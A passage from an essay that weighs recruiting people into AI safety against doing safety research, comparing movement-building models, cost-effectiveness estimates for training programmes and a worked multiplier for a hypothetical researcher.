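Kidd replied to Nanda that people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it, and that many useful ones, for example in advocacy, do not need a founder with research skills. Kidd pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first asked Nanda to mentor, and has since become one of the most impactful mentors in the field. Because Nanda was already a researcher by then, the example is good evidence that a researcher can learn to mentor on the job, but weaker evidence that someone with no research experience can run a research programme.

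If Nanda and Habryka are right, the people best qualified to build the field are often those whose research is most valuable to it. A new graduate has a low D but may choose the wrong curriculum or mentors. Ruth would probably choose better, but she would give up more.

### How a whole movement should divide its people and money

A movement has to decide how many of its members should recruit, and the answer depends on how many already do. Nuño Sempere built a mathematical model of this choice, with the economist Philip Trammell as mentor. The model describes a movement with L members and an amount of money K. Each year it spends X on direct work and Y on movement building. A share x of the members do direct work, a share y recruit, and the rest earn money and donate w each. If money earns a return i, then:

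Yearly change in money = iK − X − Y + w(1 − x − y)L

A second equation gives the change in membership. With the example values in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020), the first draft of the model, it is roughly:

Yearly change in members = B × (Y × yL)^0.22 − dL

B reflects how easy recruiting is, and d is the share of members who leave or die each year. The exponent gives recruiting diminishing returns, so doubling both the money and the people devoted to it brings in only about 36% more recruits. The movement chooses X, Y, x and y over time to do as much good as possible, counting only direct work as good. The model discounts later good at a rate δ, and η sets how quickly extra direct work loses value.

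In the 2020 draft, the share of members doing direct work eventually shrinks towards zero, although their number keeps growing. Sempere called this a "quasi-Ponzi" result. The share falls very slowly. In one of the draft's two numerical examples, it falls by 0.8% a year and halves in about 84 years. In the other, halving takes about 3,500 years. When Sempere simulated a movement with 100,000 members and $10 billion, the share who recruited settled at about 0.5%.

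A revised draft from March 2021 (Sempere 2021) found instead that the movement would eventually put nearly all its labour into either direct work or recruiting, depending on the parameters. If wages rise only as fast as productivity, the labour goes to direct work when (i − δ)/η is greater than the rate at which membership would grow without any recruiting. With a return (i) of 6%, a discount rate (δ) of 0.5% and an η of 1.1, (i − δ)/η is 5%. Trammell strongly suspected that membership would shrink without recruiting, which would favour direct work.

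*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, the version they published that November, has a third result. The movement approaches a constant size, and the shares of its members who recruit and who do direct work also become constant, but the money goes almost entirely to one activity or the other. The size levels off because the movement loses a percentage of its members each year, while recruiting becomes so hard that extra money cannot make up the loss. For example, a movement that loses 5% of its members a year and can never recruit more than 500 a year cannot grow beyond 10,000. In the comments on the published summary, Sempere explained that a movement could grow forever if money remained an effective way to recruit.

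The three versions differ mainly in what they assume about recruiting and hiring, so the model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a ratio. It also fits AI safety badly, because the published result holds only for a "patient" movement, meaning that δ is less than i − γη, where γ is the growth rate of productivity. With a 6% return, 3% growth and an η of 1.1, δ must be below 2.7%. Anyone who sees a 10% chance each year that human research will stop mattering has a δ far above that limit.

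AI safety researchers try to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which would lower δ, and to make later research more productive. Sempere and Trammell also left both of these effects out of their model. A reader pointed out that the model also omits good work's ability to attract new members. All three omissions make direct work look less valuable than it is. And because the model treats all members as identical, it can't be used to decide whether Ruth or Leon should be the one to recruit.

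### Doing some of both

Most people can spend some of their time recruiting and the rest on other work. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey suggests that some university students should spend about one full-time month on recruiting and others a full-time year. Carey calls this a "very rough sense" and expects the best estimates to change. Carey also warns against spending too long on recruiting, especially for top students, who might become distinguished academics or policymakers and may do better to prepare for those careers.

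Diminishing returns explain why the right amount of time to spend recruiting can differ so much. Suppose the first month of recruiting is worth 12 months of average research, because the recruiter starts with the friends who are easiest to persuade. Suppose also that each further month is worth half as much as the one before.

| Month of recruiting | Value in months of average research | M for Ruth | M for Leon |
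|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

Ruth should stop recruiting after four months and Leon after one. If Ruth recruited for a fifth month, her average M would still be 4.7, which she might take as a reason to continue, even though that month would do less good than a month of research.

A student who spends a year recruiting gives up a year of preparation instead of a year of research. This delays the student's research by a year, so with a 40-year career ahead, the student loses only one year of work at the end. If human research will stop mattering in ten years, the loss is proportionally larger, because the student would have been fully trained for only perhaps six or seven of those years and loses one of them.

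Established researchers can recruit as part of their work. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to help with capacity-building and thinks it is worth their time on the margin. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that supervising is fun and allows "so much more impact" by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. If Nanda makes 15 people 10% more productive, that adds the equivalent of one and a half researchers to the field without persuading anyone to join. This depends on the researcher wanting to do it. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent.

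## Estimates that put all the factors together

Few people have publicly multiplied all the factors in the formula together. The fullest attempt is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2023. The inputs describe the field as it was then, but later and simpler estimates raise the same problems.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures research in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of full-time work, starting now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist must stay in AI and work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. For example, a year of a professor's time counts as ten scientist-years, and a year of a PhD student's time counts as a tenth of one.

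The model adds up each participant's work over the 60 years after the programme begins:

Units per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × d(t) × p(t) dt

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Value of the person's job relative to a research scientist's |
| A | Ability relative to the average machine learning researcher |
| L(t) | Share of a full working year spent on research in year t |
| R(t) | Relevance of the research to safety |
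| P(t) | Productivity relative to the person's peak |
| d(t) | Time discount |
| p(t) | Chance that the person is still working in AI |

The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it, and this subtraction replaces the counterfactual share (c). S and A together correspond to relative quality (q), R to usefulness of direction (u), and the other terms to the recruit's working time (W). The model has no compounding factor.

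In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, who each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They start work in two years, retire 58 years later, and would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant to safety. Without discounting, each adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 units. The ten students add 11.6 units, which is 58 per $1 million.

### One student group, step by step

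The model's student group is a composite of well-funded groups at top universities, with a budget of $350,000. The table shows how the group's score changes as the model includes more factors.

| Factors included | Units | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 180 | 520 |
| Chance of getting each research job, and the value of that job | 170 | 470 |
| Ability and relevance | 980 | 2,800 |
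| Productivity, leaving AI and a 20% yearly discount | 50 | 140 |

The first row uses 1.16 units per student, so the group has about 155 new members. Their score rises sixfold in the third row, mostly because the model counts some safety topics as many times more relevant than adversarial robustness. It then falls to a twentieth of that in the last row. Discounting alone could cause a drop this large. At 20% a year, the 58 years of work in the simplest example would be worth 2.9 years.

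The student group's score falls less in the last step than the other student programmes' scores, because some of its members are already PhD students and will do research soon. The score of the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students, falls about seventyfold. After all the adjustments, each new member of the student group is worth about a third of a research year.

### Comparing programmes with researchers

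The Center for AI Safety also estimated what a funder would get by paying a researcher directly.

| Use of the money | Cost | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |
| A strong scientist for one year | $500,000 | 170 |
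| A strong PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 35 |

One year of the scientist's work counts as 84 units. The model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher. The money also moves the scientist from an irrelevant topic to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system. The Center for AI Safety considers this research ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two factors gives 100 units, which small adjustments for time and productivity reduce to 84. The model assumes that the PhD student is just as able, but the student produces only 8.7 units in five years because the model gives students' work a low weight.

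The student group's members are about average in ability, or 1.5 times the average if they are PhD students. If the scientist were average too, the scientist's score would be 17 instead of 170, and the group would be about eight times as cost-effective. In the model, then, research is about as cost-effective as a student group only when the scientist is exceptional.

The model compares dollars, but Ruth has to decide how to use her time. Suppose one person could run the student group for a year and take credit for all 50 units. A scientist with ten times the average ability would give up 84 units to do it, so M would be about 0.6. An average scientist working on trojans would give up 8.4 units, so M would be about 6. These multipliers are too high, because most of the group's budget pays for other people and things, but they differ for the same reason that Ruth's and Leon's do.

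### The case for a 20% discount

The Center for AI Safety argues for a 20% research discount rate mainly because new topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first. One more researcher makes a far bigger difference to a topic with three researchers than to one with 300, and early researchers influence what later ones work on. The Center thinks that if people had started on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network computes its answers) a year earlier, the topic might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. It considers even a 30% discount rate plausible, especially for people who expect advanced AI soon.

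At a 20% annual discount rate, a year of research today is worth as much as six years of research eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth less than three months of research in eight years' time. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

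The argument from growth fits a new specialty better than AI safety as a whole. By 2025 the field had over a thousand people, so a recruit to one of its established topics is more like the 300th researcher than the third. McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff supports the 20% figure only if earlier research causes the later growth, and news about AI probably causes much of it.

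In 2026, the chance that human research will soon stop mattering is a better reason for a high discount rate. Someone who puts that chance at 10% a year, and discounts later research by another 10% a year because early research has more influence, gets a discount rate of 19%.

### A conference social worth 150 research years

The Center for AI Safety applied the same method to events for professional researchers. The most cost-effective was a social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It cost $5,200 and produced 150 units, three times as many as the student group. That is 29,000 units per $1 million, about 170 times the figure for the strong scientist.

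A reader who went through the code was surprised to find that, in the model, the social added about half a research year per attendee. The Center roughly estimated how many people stayed for more than five minutes, and the model assumes that their later research became very slightly more relevant to safety. This tiny change produces a large total because the effect lasts for years and some attendees were professors, who count as ten scientists each. Nobody measured the change in relevance. The Center instead asked practitioners what they believed, and admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important number.

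If the true change in relevance were a hundredth of the guess, the social would score 290, slightly less than the undergraduate stipends. According to the student model, switching from one plausible view about relevance to another could change a programme's result a thousandfold. Most of the model's other inputs are also guesses, made "second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency.

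The cost figures are more reliable. The Atlas Fellowship ranks last largely because it budgeted roughly $80,000 per student, compared with about $2,300 for the student group. A funder can put some trust in that cost difference, but not in the difference between the estimates of 140 for the student group and 170 for the scientist.

### The cost of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin made a simpler estimate for AI Safety Camp. The organisers planned to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Holton and Yagudin combined this with their estimate that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp.

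| Yearly spending | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

For comparison, they calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, pays about $80,000 for a year of one person's AI safety research. Its grants for people who are still learning cost about $53,000 a year. Other short programmes may cost about as much per new researcher as the camp. An ML4Good bootcamp costs around €30,000 for about 20 people, so each new researcher would cost €15,000 to €30,000 if the same share of participants became researchers as at the camp.

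Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to comparing the cost of a new researcher with that of an existing one, because the field cannot have one without the other. Kidd also thought that training and mentorship limit the number of researchers more than money does. If so, a low cost per researcher can be misleading, because it leaves out most of the value of the mentors' time. MATS, for example, does not pay its mentors.

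In the comments, Holton converted the camp's results into the Center for AI Safety's unit. At $30,000 per recruit and ten research years from each, the camp would produce 333 units per $1 million. Joel Becker replied that this was much too high, because at a 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years of present research, and because the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that only half the recruits become scientists, which lowered the result to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve that to about 38.

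This is still a good result for the camp. The strong scientist's 170 includes a factor of ten for working on trojans, while Holton gave the camp's recruits no such bonus. On equally relevant problems, the scientist would score 17. A year of an ordinary researcher's work at $80,000 would score 12.5, a third of the camp's score. But if the camp cost $60,000 per new researcher, it would score only 19. If the same funder later has to pay the recruits' salaries, the funder's total cost is far higher than the cost used in these estimates.

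### Estimates from 2026

More recent estimates are narrower. Thomas-Walters checked 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only one had published a full cost per outcome, although funders had put at least $70 million into such programmes. ML4Good published its own figure in response.

Kairos announced in 2026 that it had received $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving. To match AI Safety Camp's $30,000 per new researcher, it would have to bring in almost 1,700 people with that money, more than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Kairos had already placed about 80 people in full-time roles, but its team was much smaller then, so that number is a poor guide to what it will do with the new money. A full-time role is also a stricter test than the single publication that counted for the camp, and Kairos plans to start new organisations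 as well as train people. Even so, it seems very unlikely that Kairos could bring in that many new researchers at the camp's cost per person.

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a round of 28 grants totalling $13 million, mostly outside AI safety. The funder judged the most common kinds of programme by how many people they would move into high-impact careers relative to their budgets. It estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called such figures early and uncertain.

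In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, estimated that a new graduate's safety research would do as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to the global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. A month later, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe that Hazem had attributed to the group should have been 25%. Hazem agreed, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

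That error changes the estimated value of research roughly 33-fold, but it would not change M, because a higher chance of catastrophe makes Ruth's research and her recruits' research more valuable in the same proportion. The multiplier formula therefore lets Ruth compare recruiting with research without knowing how much good a year of research does, provided that it does some good.

### Ruth's numbers

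Suppose Ruth recruits for two years. She raises each person's chance of entering the field by 30 percentage points, so c is 0.3, and recruits are half as productive as she is, so q is 0.5. They work on problems as useful as hers and recruit nobody else, so u and k are both 1. Each works for ten years, starting three years after Ruth begins, and the research discount rate is 20%:

W = 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + … + 0.8¹² = 2.29

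D = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

M = (n × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2.29) / 1.8 = 0.19 × n

Each person Ruth reaches adds 0.19 to her multiplier, M, so she has to reach just over five people in two years to break even. If she reaches 20, M is 3.8. Discounting removes more than three-quarters of the value of a recruit's ten years, but only a tenth of the value of Ruth's two years.

The value for q is reasonable for people at the start of their careers. Using data on Norwegian academics, Hazem assumed that a graduate produces 30% as much as the field's average researcher in the first two years and 70% as much in the next two. On that assumption, a graduate's first 3.6 years of work equal 1.7 years of an average researcher's.

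The value for c is more generous. In *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women*, Athey and Palikot (2022) randomised admission to two oversubscribed programmes that help women get technology jobs. The programmes raised participants' chances of getting one by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. If Ruth raised each person's chances by only 10 points, she would have to reach 16 people. She might do better than a large programme because she sees a few students every week, but jobs in AI safety are also harder to find than technology jobs.

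The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | People Ruth has to reach |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| c is 0.075, as at AI Safety Camp | 21 |
| q is 0.1 | 26 |
| u is 0.2, because most recruits work on useless problems | 26 |
| k is 1.25 | 4.2 |
| Recruits start after two years | 4.2 |
| Recruits start after five years | 8.2 |
| Recruits work for three years | 9.6 |
| Recruits work for 38 years | 4.7 |
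| The discount rate is 10% | 2.7 |
| The discount rate is 30% | 10.2 |
| Ruth's absence costs the field twice as much | 10.5 |

Doubling any one of c, q, u or k has the same effect on the estimate, so the factors to worry about are the ones Ruth knows least about. Her figure for c, q or u could easily be four or five times too high or too low. The compounding factor matters little unless recruits themselves bring in far more people than the available evidence suggests.

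The length of recruits' careers also matters little at a 20% discount rate. Wage's multiplier of 19 came from a 38-year career, but the last 28 years make almost no difference at that rate. Ruth has more to gain from helping recruits start sooner. Kairos believes that the most promising people in its programmes now take about 5 to 9 months to have an impact, compared with 1 to 3 years when it began. But this estimate covers only the top participants, perhaps a tenth of those in its research programme, so Ruth should not expect every recruit to have an impact that quickly.

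Ruth can also reach more people and spend less time on each. With BlueDot's c of about 1.4%, which is based on a guess, she would need about 110 students, which is realistic for two years of teaching. Either way, she has to add about 1.6 people to the field. She may find it more useful to ask whether she can name two people who would probably not join without her than to estimate n and c separately.

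### Whether the errors lean one way

Several small overestimates can combine into a large one. Suppose c is 0.2 instead of 0.3, q is 0.4 instead of 0.5, u is 0.8 instead of 1, and recruits start after four years instead of three. Together, these small changes raise the number of people Ruth has to reach from 5.3 to 15. People who consider only one or two of the discounts will therefore tend to overrate recruiting. Holton's first conversion left out three of them and was almost nine times as high as the last.

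Giving What We Can has published a similar calculation for donations. It estimates that the average person who pledges 10% of their income gives $100,000 over the life of the pledge. It credits itself with about $15,000 of that, after discounting for donations that come late, go to less effective charities or would have happened anyway. Three successive discounts of slightly less than half would reduce the total by the same amount.

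Programmes also choose which results to publish. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 announced its measure of success before a cohort began, so each could pick a flattering one afterwards. LASR Labs used only recruitment posts to report that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% only in an appeal for donations. AI Safety Camp, however, commissioned an outside assessment and published it, including the least flattering estimate. A commenter from MATS suggested that the camp had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. The commenter added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Funders may therefore have better evidence than the public.

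Another reason for suspicion is that recruiters often evaluate their own work, although they do not always rate it highly. In the Center for AI Safety's model, the center's own summer course, which it had already replaced, scored only 19. The center tried to lean towards optimism about other organisations' programmes when it was very uncertain, but the Atlas Fellowship still came last.

Estimates of the value of recruiting may also be too low. Holton and Yagudin treated any effect they could not measure well as negligible, including what the camp's research leads learned about leading a team. The Center for AI Safety's unit gives no value to recruits who go into policy. Forecasts can also prove too pessimistic. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a cash-transfer programme in Nigeria that was twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected. The programme became more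 efficient as it grew, but it also benefited by chance from a fall in the value of the Nigerian currency.

The most important omission could be rare, very large successes. A commenter who has selected participants for ML4Good wrote that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the programme exists mainly for them. But the most impressive applicants are the most likely to get into AI safety without help, as Thomas-Walters told another commenter. A programme's effect on them therefore depends on whether their extra output outweighs their lower c.

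Rare successes can bias estimates in either direction. Suppose one recruit in a hundred does as much good as a hundred ordinary recruits, so the true average is about twice the value of an ordinary recruit. Most programmes with 20 recruits will have no exceptional one, and their averages will be about half the true figure. About one programme in six will have exactly one, and its average will be about three times the true figure. People are likely to hear much more about the programmes that found somebody exceptional, so the best-known results probably exaggerate what Ruth can expect.

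Even if people consistently exaggerate the value of recruits, M may not be too high, because researchers exaggerate the value of research too. They judge their own work, and the successful ones attract the most attention. The Center for AI Safety's comparison favours research by giving the scientist ten times the average ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part of AI safety work is making its effect positive at all, since even nonsense does harm by distracting people. Ruth therefore has to be as sceptical about the two years of research in D as she is about her recruits.
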